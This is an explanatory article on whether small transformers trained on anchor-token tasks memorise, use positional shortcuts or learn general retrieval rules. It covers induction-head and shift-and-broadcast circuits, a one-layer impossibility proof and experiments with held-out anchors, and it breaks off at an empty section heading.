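# Do small transformers trained on anchor-token tasks memorise, retrieve from context or learn a general rule?

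## What is an anchor-token task, and what could a model learn from it?

An anchor-token task is a small artificial exercise in which a language model receives a short sequence of tokens. One of them, the anchor, marks which other token matters or which operation to apply, and the model has to produce the matching output. For example, the task might be to return the item that follows 3. Researchers like such exercises because they write the correct rule themselves, choose which sequences the model trains on, and need little computing power. But they can't tell from a perfect score how the model gets its answers. It may have stored the training sequences in its weights, it may pick the output by position, or it may find the anchor. If it does find the anchor, researchers still need to know whether it can do so for any token or only for the anchors it trained on.

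### How a transformer turns a sequence into a prediction

The models in these experiments are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, each numbered in a fixed vocabulary. The numbers are only labels, so before training, token 42 is no closer to token 43 than to token 3, even if the experimenter thinks of them as integers. The transformer first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector that training normally adjusts, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence.

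The vectors then pass through one or more layers, whose central part is attention. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the basic action of an attention head as moving information from one position to another. For the position that is about to make a prediction, the head computes a "query" vector. For that position and each earlier one it computes a "key" vector (standard jargon, and nothing to do with the key items of anchor tasks). The better a key matches the query, the more its position contributes. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, write the weight that position *t* gives to position *s* as proportional to

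exp((W_K x_s) · (W_Q x_t)),

where x_s and x_t are the current vectors at the two positions and W_K and W_Q are matrices of learned weights. The attention weights add up to one. The head mixes the information at those positions in these proportions and adds the result to the vector at position *t*. A layer can run several heads in parallel, and it usually ends with a feed-forward network, which processes each position on its own.

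After the last layer, the unembedding converts the final vector at a position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. Training compares the probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights in small steps to make that token more likely.

None of this would help on an anchor task without attention. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, just an embedding and an unembedding, which can predict only from the current token. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but the last token of an anchor task gives almost no information about the answer on its own.

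### The anchor function and its reading-comprehension variant

The term comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Anchor Function*, a preprint that the *Journal of Machine Learning* has since published. Take a sequence of *n* tokens in which exactly one of the first *n* − 1 equals the anchor *a*. Then

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = g(xᵢ₊₁), where xᵢ = a.

The key item is xᵢ₊₁, the token right after the anchor, and *g* is some operation on it. In the simplest case, *g* changes nothing and the function copies the key item. With 3 as the anchor, the sequence (12, 33, 14, 3, 42, 22, 32, 20, 28) then gives 42, which follows the 3. If *g* added one, the output would be 43. The other seven numbers are noise items and do not affect the output.

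Zhang and colleagues compare the copying task to finding a name in "He is from China, his name is Mike, he likes reading", where "name is" is the anchor and "Mike" is the key item. They also compare "summation of 1, 16, 17" with "product of 1, 16, 17", where the anchor word determines the operation on the numbers.

In the published version, Zhang and colleagues use nine-token sequences by default and draw the non-anchor tokens at random from 20 to 99, which allows roughly 13 million billion different sequences for a single anchor. (The 12 and 14 in the worked example fall outside that range, so it is an illustration and not a sequence from the data.) The standard model has four layers with four heads each, while GPT-3 has 96 layers.

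A second task from the same paper matters more for the question of generality. Zhang and colleagues call it reading comprehension, and its sequences have the form

(a₁, x₁, a₂, x₂, a₃, x₃, a₄, x₄, a).

Each of four different anchors, chosen from 1 to 8, is followed by an item from 20 to 100. The last token, the query, repeats one of the anchors, and the correct output is the item that followed that anchor. For example, (5, 47, 2, 81, 7, 36, 1, 64, 7) gives 36. The task is like picking out a word in a question and scanning a passage for it.

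Other researchers call this form associative recall. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the most studied tasks of its type. *Tasklets* (2026), a benchmark for comparing model architectures, includes a version with 32 queries after a context of 128 tokens, and a noisy version with distractor tokens scattered among the pairs. Other papers may call the anchor a key, a cue or a trigger.

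This form differs from the single-anchor task because the model cannot know which cue-target pairs matter until the probe arrives, as *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out for its task with 16 pairs. In the single-anchor task, the experimenter fixes one anchor for every sequence before training, whereas in reading comprehension the query determines the anchor each time.

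### Five ways to the same answer

Suppose a training set is deliberately badly designed. Every sequence has the reading-comprehension form, but the query always repeats the third anchor, and the token 8 never appears. One such sequence is (5, 47, 2, 81, 7, 36, 1, 64, 7), with answer 36. At least five solutions would produce this answer.

The narrowest thing a model could learn is to memorise, with its weights storing this sequence, or enough of it to tell it from the others, together with the answer 36. Reading comprehension as Zhang and colleagues define it allows about 290 billion sequences (1,680 ordered choices of four anchors, 81 possible values for each of four items, four possible queries). They train on 1,000 of them, so a fresh random sequence will almost never match a stored one. Partial memorising requires storing less and is harder to detect. In the careless set, 81 stored facts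 of the form "36 in sixth place, so answer 36" would be enough. Zhang and colleagues raise a very similar concern. If the same item can appear in the same place in both training and test data, a good test score doesn't show whether the model is copying the item or using stored pairs of value and position.

A positional shortcut picks a token from the input by its position. In the careless set, the shortcut is to always return the sixth token. If the query were equally likely to repeat any of the four anchors, this shortcut would be right only about a quarter of the time.

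A positional shortcut can also work when the answer's position varies. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) study a task in which an anchor occurs twice, and the model must output the token that followed it the first time. They put ℓ noise items before the first anchor and another ℓ between the answer and the second anchor. The second anchor is then at position T = 2ℓ + 3 and the answer at ℓ + 2, which is always (T + 1)/2. With ℓ = 3, the second anchor is the ninth token and the answer is the fifth. A model can reach 100% training accuracy by this arithmetic, without matching the anchors. But if there is one noise item before the first anchor and five after the answer, the second anchor is still the ninth token while the answer is the third, so the shortcut returns noise.

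In anchor-specific retrieval, the weights in effect store a list of the tokens that served as anchors in training, and the model can find any of these in the sequence and take the item after it. This works with new combinations of items and new orders of the pairs, but not with a new anchor. Bietti and colleagues saw this pattern in a two-layer transformer trained on character sequences with Shakespeare's letter statistics, in which a few anchors were always followed by an output that changed from sequence to sequence. When the anchors were the same characters throughout training, the relevant attention head was active only for those characters. When the anchors changed at random between sequences, the head was active for every repeated token. Accuracy was over 99% with fixed anchors and 95% with random ones, so judging by accuracy alone would favour the narrower mechanism.

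Anchor-general retrieval finds the earlier occurrence of the query token, whatever that token is, and returns the token that followed it. The best-known mechanism for this is the induction head, an attention head that attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token.

The broadest solution also applies an operation to the token it retrieves. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the anchor *a* means "add *a*", so f(x) = x + a. The example sequence would then give 36 + 7 = 43, and plain copying would fail. In other tasks, a pair of anchors applies two operations in turn. Musat and colleagues describe a chained form, *k*-hop induction, in which the retrieved token becomes the next token to look up. When the operation is copying, as in the careless set, this solution gives the same outputs as anchor-general retrieval.

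The other four part company as soon as the sequence changes in the right way:

| Test sequence | Correct output | Memorising (whole sequences) | Positional shortcut | Anchor-specific retrieval | Anchor-general retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 47, 2, 81, 7, 36, 1, 64, 7), from training | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| (5, 52, 2, 29, 7, 90, 1, 73, 7), new items | 90 | no stored answer | 90 | 90 | 90 |
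| (5, 47, 2, 81, 7, 36, 1, 64, 2), query repeats the second anchor | 81 | no stored answer | 36 | 81 | 81 |
| (5, 47, 8, 81, 7, 36, 1, 64, 8), anchor absent from training | 81 | no stored answer | 36 | unpredictable | 81 |

The test people usually run, shown in the row with new items, uses fresh sequences from the same recipe as the training data. It rules out only the memorising of whole sequences. Changing the query produces a sequence that the careless recipe could never have generated, so this test is out-of-distribution and exposes the shortcut. To tell the two kinds of retrieval apart, the experimenter needs a held-out anchor, a token that never served as an anchor in training.

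### Retrieval is already a rule

The question of whether a small model merely retrieves or has learned a rule resembles a dispute about large models. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes a split over in-context learning, which means using information in the input without any change to the weights. Some studies attribute it to memorising vast amounts of data, and others to a symbolic algorithm.

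In anchor tasks, retrieving from context can itself be a general rule. The procedure "find the earlier copy of the query and return the next token" gives correct outputs for sequences the model has never seen. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) make this point about induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, arguing that they implement a simple algorithm rather than a fixed table of word statistics. The pattern [A][B] … [A] → [B] applies "regardless of what A and B are", although they allow that some heads may specialise. Even retrieval that is specific to one anchor generalises over items. It is therefore more useful to ask which of items, positions, anchors and operations a procedure generalises over, because a model can generalise fully over one and fail on another.

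A related but different distinction is between in-context and in-weights learning. In-weights learning means answering from associations that training has stored in the parameters. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) gives two examples. The name of the first man on the moon has to come from the weights. But if Anna and Grzegorz walk up a hill and Anna comes down, the model can get the name of the person still up there from the question, even if "Grzegorz" is unfamiliar.

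Some training data let a model either recall a label from its weights or copy it from the context. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of eight pairs of a handwritten character and its label, followed by a final character to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, and in some sequences the final character's class also appeared three times among the eight pairs, so either method would work. The researchers therefore tested each ability separately. To test in-context learning, they used characters that were absent from training and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1 in each sequence, so the model could find the answer only in the context. To test in-weights learning, they kept the trained labels but left the final character's class out of the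 context. One model may also use both methods. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different group, analyse a simplified model in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* that has an in-context predictor, an in-weights predictor and a gate that chooses between them.

Of the five solutions, memorising is in-weights learning, but some of the others do not fit neatly into either category. A positional shortcut takes its output token from the context, but the weights store which position to take it from. Anchor-specific retrieval also finds the item in the context, but it relies on the weights to recognise the anchor. Evidence that a model uses its context therefore does not show that it would handle a new anchor.

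### When does a held-out anchor have a right answer?

Suppose a model has trained on the single-anchor task with 3 as the anchor, and an experimenter gives it (43, 33, 61, 5, 20, 89, 44, 24, 56), hoping for 20 because 5 is the "new anchor". Nothing in the sequence marks 5 as the anchor, so the item after 61 or 89 would be just as good an answer. The rule "return what follows 3" fits the training data perfectly and gives no output for this sequence, though a person might guess that 5 is special because every other number lies between 20 and 99. If the model fails here, we can't tell from the failure whether it memorises, retrieves or follows a rule. The anchor's identity was available only from training, so it has to be stored in the weights, and anchor-specific retrieval is the most anyone could fairly expect.

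Reading comprehension is different because the query identifies the anchor. In (5, 47, 8, 81, 7, 36, 1, 64, 8), the final 8 is the query and matches the earlier 8. The answer is the token after that earlier 8, which is 81, whether or not 8 appeared in training.

Musat and colleagues offer a way to make this precise: swap the tokens for others consistently and see whether the task survives. In associative recall the sequence ab…a has the answer b, and after relabelling, uv…u has the answer v. The same mechanism solves both, and a model that depends on this relation, not on particular tokens, is the kind that generalises to unseen ones. Other tasks rest on fixed relations between tokens. If V is the vocabulary and R the set of token combinations for which such a relation holds, the permitted relabellings π are those that leave R intact:

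Aut(V, R) = {π : w ∈ R ⇔ π(w) ∈ R}.

The single-anchor task fits this scheme if "is the anchor" counts as a relation that holds of 3 alone. Any permitted relabelling must then leave 3 unchanged, so no other token can take its place. The "add *a*" task has a similar problem. Tokens are arbitrary labels, and nothing in a sequence with a new anchor 11 shows that 11 means "add eleven". A model might still extend the pattern if its embeddings had come to reflect numerical order. That would be interesting, but a failure would be only weak evidence about its ability to retrieve.

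A training set can break the task's symmetry. If 8 never occurs as an anchor in training, the data are equally consistent with a list of seven recognised anchors and with a general matching rule. The held-out test is worth running on reading comprehension because the held-out cases have a right answer, but a model can fit the training data without learning to find it.

A test on held-out anchors can also mislead if the anchor token is completely new to the model. Such a token still has its random initial embedding, and the matching may fail for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues note a similar problem with key items, which a network cannot return if they come from a range of values it never saw in training, because it never learned an encoding for them. A held-out anchor that appeared in training as an item or as noise has a trained embedding and lacks only experience in the anchor's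 role, so a failure on it is much easier to interpret.

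## How does a small transformer find the item that follows an anchor?

In the sequence (43, 61, 29, 88, 3, 57, 24, 90, 35), with 3 as the anchor, the answer is 57. The starting vector for the 57 encodes its value and its position, sixth, but not that the token before it is a 3. That information is in the vector one place to the left. An attention head in the first layer can select the 3 by its content, or the sixth place by its position, but it cannot select whatever follows a 3. Small transformers solve this with two layers. The first copies information about each token one place to the right, so the vector for the 57 now includes information about the 3. The second uses that information to find the 57.

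Researchers have described two circuits (groups of model components that together do one job) that work this way. Both start with the same copying step but differ in how the second layer finds the right position, and that difference matters a great deal for new anchors.

### Shift, mark, broadcast

Zhang and colleagues worked out the first circuit in a two-layer model trained on the single-anchor task. The first layer's attention turns (x₁, x₂, x₃, …, x₉) into (x₁, x₁, x₂, …, x₈), which they call a shift. The layer then adds this shifted copy to the original vectors. In the example, the vector at the sixth position then contains both the 57 and the 3, and the vector at the seventh contains the 24 and the 57.

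This step depends on position and hardly at all on the tokens. Two random vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so an untrained head barely favours any position over another. Training turns each position's query vector until it points the same way as the previous position's key vector. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the learned attention weights with an exact shift to the previous position, the predictions stayed correct, so the finer details of the learned pattern can't matter much.

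The feed-forward network acts next. It would have been useless before the shift, but the sixth vector now contains the shifted 3, so the network can recognise that vector by testing it alone. After this step, the vectors at the other eight positions point in nearly the same direction, while the sixth is roughly perpendicular to them. This in effect marks the position that holds both the anchor and the key item.

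The second layer can then find the marked position from its attention scores. Call the query vector of an unmarked position α and that of the marked position β. The corresponding key vectors are roughly −α and −β. The last position is unmarked, so it gives the other unmarked positions a score of −α·α and the marked one a score of −α·β. The second score is higher whenever β is shorter than α. Every score may be negative, but only the differences between them affect the attention weights. With scores of −9 and −1, for example, the marked position would get e⁸, or about 3,000, times the weight of any other position, and more than 99% of the total.

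Positions seven and eight attend to the marked position in the same way, which is why Zhang and colleagues call this a broadcast. The first five positions come before it and cannot attend to it, so they receive mixtures irrelevant to the answer. At the last position, the model adds the broadcast vector to the unmarked vector already there. The unmarked part raises the scores of all tokens from 20 to 100 by about the same amount, and the broadcast part singles out 57.

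The last token does not affect this process. If 72 replaced the final 35, the query would still be α. The feed-forward weights store the anchor's identity as the ability to detect a shifted 3, so the retrieval is anchor-specific.

A variant of the task shows how closely the circuit follows the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a two-layer model, with two heads per layer, on sequences containing one of two anchors. The key item was the next token after a 3, as before, but two places after a 4. One first-layer head learned to shift by one place and the other by two, and both did so on every test sequence, whichever anchor it contained. Each position therefore holds its own token and the two before it, so the model only has to mark the position that has a 3 one place back or a 4 two places back. When the anchors are in the same place, the second layer broadcasts from one position later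 for a 4 than for a 3. A third anchor with its key item three places away would need a shift that neither head provides.

A transformer does not have to use this circuit to solve the task. Zhang and colleagues removed components of the two-layer model and trained each version five times. The full model reached 100% test accuracy every time. One version had no feed-forward network, no layer normalisation, no addition of each layer's input to its output, and no mask to hide later tokens. It could also reach 100%, though its results varied widely between runs. Oddly, restoring a few of the removed parts made it generalise very badly in all five runs.

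The stripped-down model also uses a different circuit for the same task, though on a good run it is equally accurate. Without the mask, the anchor's position can attend to the token after it, so the first layer copies the key item onto the anchor's position and spreads the anchor's information over the other positions. The second layer then broadcasts the vector that holds the key item. The detailed analysis of the first circuit also comes from a model's behaviour with the anchor in fifth place, so it is best read as a description of one solution.

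### Matching the last token: induction heads

In reading comprehension, the model has to use the final token to choose between the items that follow anchors, so marking those items isn't enough. In (5, 47, 2, 81, 7, 36, 1, 64, 7), four different items follow an anchor, and a feed-forward network that marked them all would leave the second layer with four candidates. An induction head can pick out the item after the earlier 7, because its query carries the current token.

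If the current token has several earlier copies, the usual definition uses the most recent one, and if it has none, the output is a special "none" symbol. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformers for particular tasks, notes that other versions each need a slightly different construction.

Two matrices describe what a head does. The query-key matrix W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K determines where the head attends. Position *t* gives position *s* the score

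x_tᵀ W_QK x_s.

The output-value matrix W_OV = W_O W_V determines what the head then writes, which is the attention-weighted average of the vectors W_OV x_s.

Bietti and colleagues wrote down weights that make two heads in successive layers work as an induction circuit. Let p_t be the vector for position *t* and e_a the embedding of token *a*. The first head, the previous-token head, has the query-key matrix

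W_QK¹ = Σ_t p_t p_{t−1}ᵀ.

Each product p_t p_{t−1}ᵀ gives a high score when position *t* is the query and position *t* − 1 is the key. The head therefore attends one place back, and its output-value matrix writes a transformed copy of the token at that position, e′_a = W_OV¹ e_a, which is nearly perpendicular to e_a. The transformation lets the next layer distinguish "this token is a 7" from "the previous token was a 7".

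The second head is the induction head proper. Its matrices are

W_QK² = Σ_{a∈A} e_a e′_aᵀ  and  W_OV² with W_OV² e_b ≈ u_b for every token *b*,

where *A* is a set of tokens and u_b is the vector that the unembedding reads as "predict *b*". The first matrix gives a high score when the current token is *a* and the token before the attended position was also *a*. The second copies the attended token to the output.

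Here is a made-up example with idealised weights. Suppose the sequence is (5, 47, 7, 36, 7), a match scores 5, and everything else scores 0. (Many models also have a term in the attention weights that depends on position alone, left out here.)

| Position | Token | Copied from the previous position | Score for the final 7 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | nothing | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 47 | 5 | 0 | 0.007 |
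| 3 | 7 | 47 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 36 | 7 | 5 | 0.974 |
| 5 | 7 | 36 | 0 | 0.007 |

The attention weight at position 4 is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4), or about 97%, so the head copies 36. The head attends to the token after the earlier 7, not to the 7 itself, because the previous-token head wrote its copy of the 7 at that position.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a transformer with two layers, one head in each and no feed-forward network can find the item that follows an anchor. The first layer can work by position alone and the second by content alone. There is also causal evidence that trained models rely on the second-layer heads, called induction heads. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output, while leaving intact what they passed to the second layer, lowered accuracy at the end of training only from 99.99%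 to 99.98%. The first-layer heads therefore mattered almost entirely for what they supplied to the induction heads.

The shift-and-broadcast circuit and the induction circuit both begin by moving information one place to the right. In the shift-and-broadcast circuit, the feed-forward network then compares each shifted token with a fixed anchor, and the query at the last position is the same whatever token is there. In an induction circuit, the attention compares each shifted token with the last token of the sequence. If the final 7 in the table became a 5, the induction head would attend to position 2 and return 47.

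### Why one layer has such trouble

Both circuits need the first layer to put two neighbouring tokens into one vector. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a model without this step has to grow with the length of the sequence. If a one-layer transformer solves the task for sequences of length *n*, then

(number of heads) × (vector dimension) × (bits of precision)

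must be at least proportional to *n*. With two layers, the number of heads and the dimension can stay constant, and the precision need only grow with the logarithm of *n*, as long as there are no more than *n* different tokens.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has *k* bits, f₁ to f_k, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. They build the sequence

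(e₁, f₁, e₂, f₂, …, e_k, f_k, ?),

in which every *e* is 0 except the one before the bit Bob wants, which is a question mark. An induction head at the final question mark would return exactly that bit.

In a single layer, the head's output is a ratio of two sums over positions. Each term depends only on the token at one position and on the final question mark, which Alice and Bob both know. Alice can therefore add up the terms for her bits without knowing Bob's tokens and send him the totals. Bob then adds his own terms and finishes the calculation. To let Bob recover any bit he chooses, Alice's message must contain at least *k* bits, so the totals must be at least that large. The number of heads, the dimension and the precision determine their size. The argument doesn't work for two layers, because the vectors entering the second layer already mix Alice's tokens with Bob's.

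The same proof works even if the model has only one fixed anchor to recognise. The question mark is the only symbol that marks an answer in the proof, and the sums separate just as well if the last token is a noise item. So the theorem concerns the difficulty of joining an anchor to its neighbour.

The communication argument barely applies to sequences as short as those in the anchor experiments. With nine tokens, Alice has only four bits to send, and a vector of hundreds of numbers can hold far more. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that a one-layer model could not generalise at all on the single-anchor task. Bietti and colleagues got about 55% from one layer on their character sequences, far below their two-layer models. In principle, a single layer could gather all nine tokens and their positions into the last vector, and the feed-forward network could work out the answer from there, but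 training apparently doesn't produce a version of this that generalises. When Zhang and colleagues built the one-place shift into the one-layer model by hand, it fitted the task easily, which suggests that the missing shift was the obstacle.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that, for any *k*, two-layer transformers can also represent induction heads that match the last *k* tokens instead of only the last one.

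### A matching circuit can still have a list of anchors

An induction head compares the current token with earlier ones, but the set *A* in its query-key matrix means that it won't necessarily work for every token.

Leave out the transformation of the copies, which changes nothing essential, and write the matrix as

W = Σ_{a∈A} e_a e_aᵀ.

A token *v* that meets its own copy gets the score

e_vᵀ W e_v = Σ_{a∈A} (e_v · e_a)².

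If all embeddings have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the score is 1 when *v* belongs to *A* and 0 when it doesn't. If *A* is the set of trained anchors, the head does compare tokens, but only those in *A*. If *A* is the whole vocabulary, W acts as the identity matrix on every embedding, and any token matches its own copy.

Suppose *A* contains the anchors 1 to 7 and the sequence is (5, 47, 8, 36, 8). Every score is zero, so each position gets a fifth of the attention. Since 8 appears twice, the idealised head would return 8, the anchor itself. A real model's mistake would be messier, but it would also have nothing in the sequence to match on.

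Real embeddings overlap a little, which makes the two cases less distinct. Random vectors of length one in *d* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*d*, so a token outside *A* gets a score of about |A|/*d*, where |A| is the number of anchors on the list. With 7 anchors and 128 dimensions, this is about 0.05, against 1.05 for an anchor on the list. With 1,000 anchors in the same 128 dimensions, it is 7.8 against 8.8. A long enough list is therefore close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and a new token gets nearly the same score as an old one even though training stored nothing about it. This is a calculation with random vectors, not an experiment, and trained embeddings have more structure. But it suggests that the number of training anchors relative to the dimension of the vectors matters.

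Would training actually produce a sum over anchors? Bietti and colleagues argue that it would. They treat each weight matrix as an associative memory, a store of pairs in which presenting one member brings up the other. If the vectors u_i and v_j are nearly perpendicular within each set, the matrix

W = Σ_{i,j} α_ij v_j u_iᵀ

stores a link of strength α_ij between u_i and v_j, which one can read off again as v_jᵀ W u_i. They show that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights in small steps, builds up matrices of this form. In a simplified version of their task, three gradient steps on the right matrices in the right order are enough to recover an induction circuit.

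The form of the score shows where the list comes from. The derivative of x_tᵀ W x_s with respect to W is x_t x_sᵀ, so every training step adds to W products whose left factor is the vector at a query position. In the anchor tasks of Zhang and colleagues, the training loss counts only the prediction at the last position, and in reading comprehension that position always holds an anchor. A token that never serves as a query never supplies a left factor. If the embeddings are also fixed and nearly perpendicular, the head cannot learn to match that token. Trained embeddings, or a loss that counts the prediction at every position, could change this.

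Bietti and colleagues tested their account on a simplified two-layer transformer with fixed random embeddings of 128 dimensions. For each pair that a matrix should store, they checked whether inputting one member gave the correct partner the highest score. The trained matrices stored the expected pairs, and the model reached near-perfect accuracy on the tokens after repeated anchors. The previous-token head stored a separate association for each position, such as position 10 with position 9, and learned those for early positions much faster.

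Bietti and colleagues' comparison of fixed and changing anchors is consistent with this account. With fixed anchors, *A* contains only a few characters. With anchors drawn afresh for each sequence, *A* contains every possible anchor, which is why the head was active on every repeat. The model also learned more slowly with changing anchors, and they suggest this is because the query-key matrix has more pairs to store. If the model had learned to compare any two tokens in a single step of training, the number of possible anchors should have mattered less.

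Accuracy was slightly lower with changing anchors, probably because two predictions conflicted rather than because the matching was worse. Most repeated characters in a sequence aren't anchors, and after those the ordinary letter statistics give the better prediction. If a head is active on every repeat, the rest of the model has to select between its prediction and the one from the letter statistics. Fixed anchors avoid this conflict because the feed-forward network can leave them out of its letter statistics.

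The result with changing anchors doesn't show whether the model learned a general rule. The researchers drew the anchors from the same distribution as the text, so any of the 65 characters could be an anchor in training. A head active on all 65 might have a general matching rule or a complete list of them, and tests with only those characters can't distinguish the two.

### Exact lookup or weighted counting?

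*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lookup described so far, in which an induction head finds a match and copies the token that followed it, is only a limiting case. The paper studies sequences in which each token's probabilities depend on the previous *k* tokens. These probabilities are new for every sequence, so the model has to estimate them from the tokens it has seen so far.

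For *k* = 1, their circuit predicts token *m* with probability

P(m) = (e^β N₁(m) + N₀(m)) / (e^β N₁ + N₀).

N₁(m) is the number of times *m* came right after a copy of the current token, N₀(m) is the number of its other appearances, and N₁ and N₀ are the totals over all tokens. The number β is the strength of a match. The table above nearly follows this formula with β = 5, except that their construction excludes the first position. As β grows, the unmatched tokens lose their influence and the head becomes an exact lookup. At moderate values, every token in the sequence keeps some influence.

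This softness is useful with longer contexts. When *k* = 2 and both kinds of match have strength β, an earlier position that shares both preceding tokens gets a weight of e^{2β}, and one that shares a single token gets e^β. If the full context has never appeared before, the model uses the partial matches instead. The head can also put a constant share of attention on a token that marks the beginning of the sequence. This has the same effect as adding a small constant to every count, an old statistical method for avoiding zero probabilities.

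D'Angelo and colleagues found these patterns in trained models, including a standard two-layer transformer, using five tokens and *k* = 2. When partial matches in the data were informative, the models spread attention over them even if a beginning token was available. When partial matches were uninformative and the beginning token was available, the models attended to the exact matches and that token.

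In an anchor task, attention to unmatched tokens only adds noise, so training should push β up. How large β must be depends on the length of the sequence. A match of strength 5 takes about 95% of the attention among nine positions but only 13% among a thousand. The correct item would usually still score highest, since the remaining attention is spread over many others, but the same circuit's attention would look much less concentrated.

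The same paper contains a result that bears more directly on new anchors. Suppose the training data treat all tokens alike, so that swapping token names throughout leaves the probability of every sequence unchanged. Suppose also that the weights start at zero and that training follows an idealised version of gradient descent on unlimited data. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the trained model must then treat all tokens alike too. The part of the query-key matrix that compares tokens has to take the form

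c₁ I + c₂ 𝟏𝟏ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and 𝟏𝟏ᵀ is a matrix of ones. Such a matrix gives one score to any two equal tokens and another to any two different ones, so it can test whether tokens are equal and nothing else. The theorem doesn't say how large c₁ will be, and it applies to a simplified transformer in which every token has its own separate coordinate.

Holding out the anchor 8 breaks this symmetry. The seven trained anchors must still have the same self-match score as each other, but the score for 8 can differ from theirs and can be zero. In this simplified transformer, 8 would score zero if it never appeared in the query position during training, because the weights start at zero and no training step would change the relevant ones. If a model's matching head does handle a held-out anchor in such a setting, there must be another cause, most obviously embeddings in which the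 new anchor overlaps with the old ones.

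## For anchors it has seen, does the model follow the anchor or only the position?

A small transformer can learn to follow an anchor it saw in training to new items in new positions, as long as the training data offer no easier way to find the answer. If the answer's position is also predictable, the model may learn the position instead and can still reach the same training accuracy.

### New items in new places

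In the single-anchor task of Zhang and colleagues, the 3 can stand in any of the first eight places, so a model that always returned the token in one fixed place would be right only about one time in eight. A high score on fresh sequences rules out this simplest positional shortcut, but the model could still be using a stored table of items and places, with an entry for "42 in fourth place, after the anchor".

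To make such a table useless, Zhang and colleagues split the data by remainders. In a nine-token training sequence, a number *x* may be the key item in place *i* only if

x mod 8 ≠ i − 2,

where x mod 8 is the remainder that *x* leaves on division by 8. In a test sequence, the two sides must be equal. The number 42 leaves a remainder of 2, so in training it can follow the anchor in every place except the fourth, and in the test it is the key item only in fourth place. With 80 possible items and eight possible places there are 640 combinations, and this split keeps 80 of them for the test, one for each item.

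A transformer with 5.6 million parameters generalised very well across this split after training on about 600 sequences. If the items were evenly spread, each was the key item seven or eight times, and about a third of the permitted combinations never appeared in training. An LSTM, an older network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, needed about 2,200 sequences to do as well with 5.3 million parameters. A fully connected network, which takes in all nine tokens at once and has no attention, failed to generalise even with 416 million parameters. These results come from ten random starts per setting.

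Zhang and colleagues leave open why the fully connected network fails, but the split suggests a reason. The network has separate weights for each position, and a 42 in the fourth position is always noise in training, so the weights there learn only to ignore it. A transformer applies the same matrices at every position, so it can use what it learned from 42s in other positions.

The exact ratio between 600 and 2,200 isn't very informative, because training used batches of 100 sequences for the transformer and 10 for the two models compared with it. The paper's appendix also lists a hidden size of 4 for both of those models, which can't be right for networks with millions of parameters.

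Another experiment gives some evidence that the network does not memorise whole sequences. The researchers changed the labels of a random 20% of the sequences from the key item to the number one higher. A network that stored its training sequences could have learned these exceptions too. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues report that the network got the unaltered sequences right and the altered ones wrong, much as it did when identical sequences had conflicting labels. The published version is less clear on this point and gives a probability of 80% for the key item and 20% for the number above it.

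### Does the model know the operation or only the pairs?

The split by remainders doesn't rule out memorisation, because every item can follow the 3 somewhere in training. A model could store 80 pairs ("3 then 42 gives 42" and so on) and recognise each pair wherever it appears. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection, noting that the network may have learned only shift invariance and not the operation. They don't discuss a simpler alternative. The 3 is the only token outside the range from 20 to 99, so a model could also pass by returning whatever follows the out-of-range token.

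Their ten-anchor task tests whether the model can answer without having stored the anchor-item pair. The anchors are the numbers 1 to 10, and anchor *a* means "add *a* to the next token". For each anchor, they keep the eight key items from 12 + 8a to 19 + 8a for the test and train on the rest of the range from 20 to 100. For anchor 5, the test items are 52 to 59. In training the model sees 5 followed by 70, and 4 followed by 55, but never 5 followed by 55. To answer 60 in the test, it has to combine what it learned about 5 and 55 separately, because it has no stored answer for that pair.

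The transformer generalised well for most of the ten anchors but less well for 1, 2 and 10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the correct outputs for these three occur less often in training. Counting the training pairs supports this for 1 and 10. Anchor 1's test answers run from 21 to 28. The only way to get 21 is 20 + 1, which is a test pair, so 21 is never a correct answer in training. One training pair gives 22 and seven give 28, while most outputs have nine or ten pairs. Anchor 10's test answers also become rarer towards the top of the range, from eight training pairs for 102 to one for 109. A failure on 20 + 1 is therefore weak evidence about whether the model can add one. But anchor 2's test answers, 30 to 37, have nine training pairs each, so something else must make it harder.

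Good results on the other seven anchors are strong evidence that the model applies an operation rather than looking up pairs. But it could get these results without a general rule of addition, by learning a separate offset for each of the ten anchors.

Following an anchor can also be easier in one direction than the other. In another task, the last token repeats one of the anchor's two neighbours, and the model must return the other. In the sequence (20, 35, 61, 3, 48, 77, 52, 90, 61), the anchor is 3 and the answer is 48. If the last token were 48, the answer would be 61. The transformer consistently generalised better when the answer came after the anchor than when it came before. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for this.

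### When the position gives the answer away

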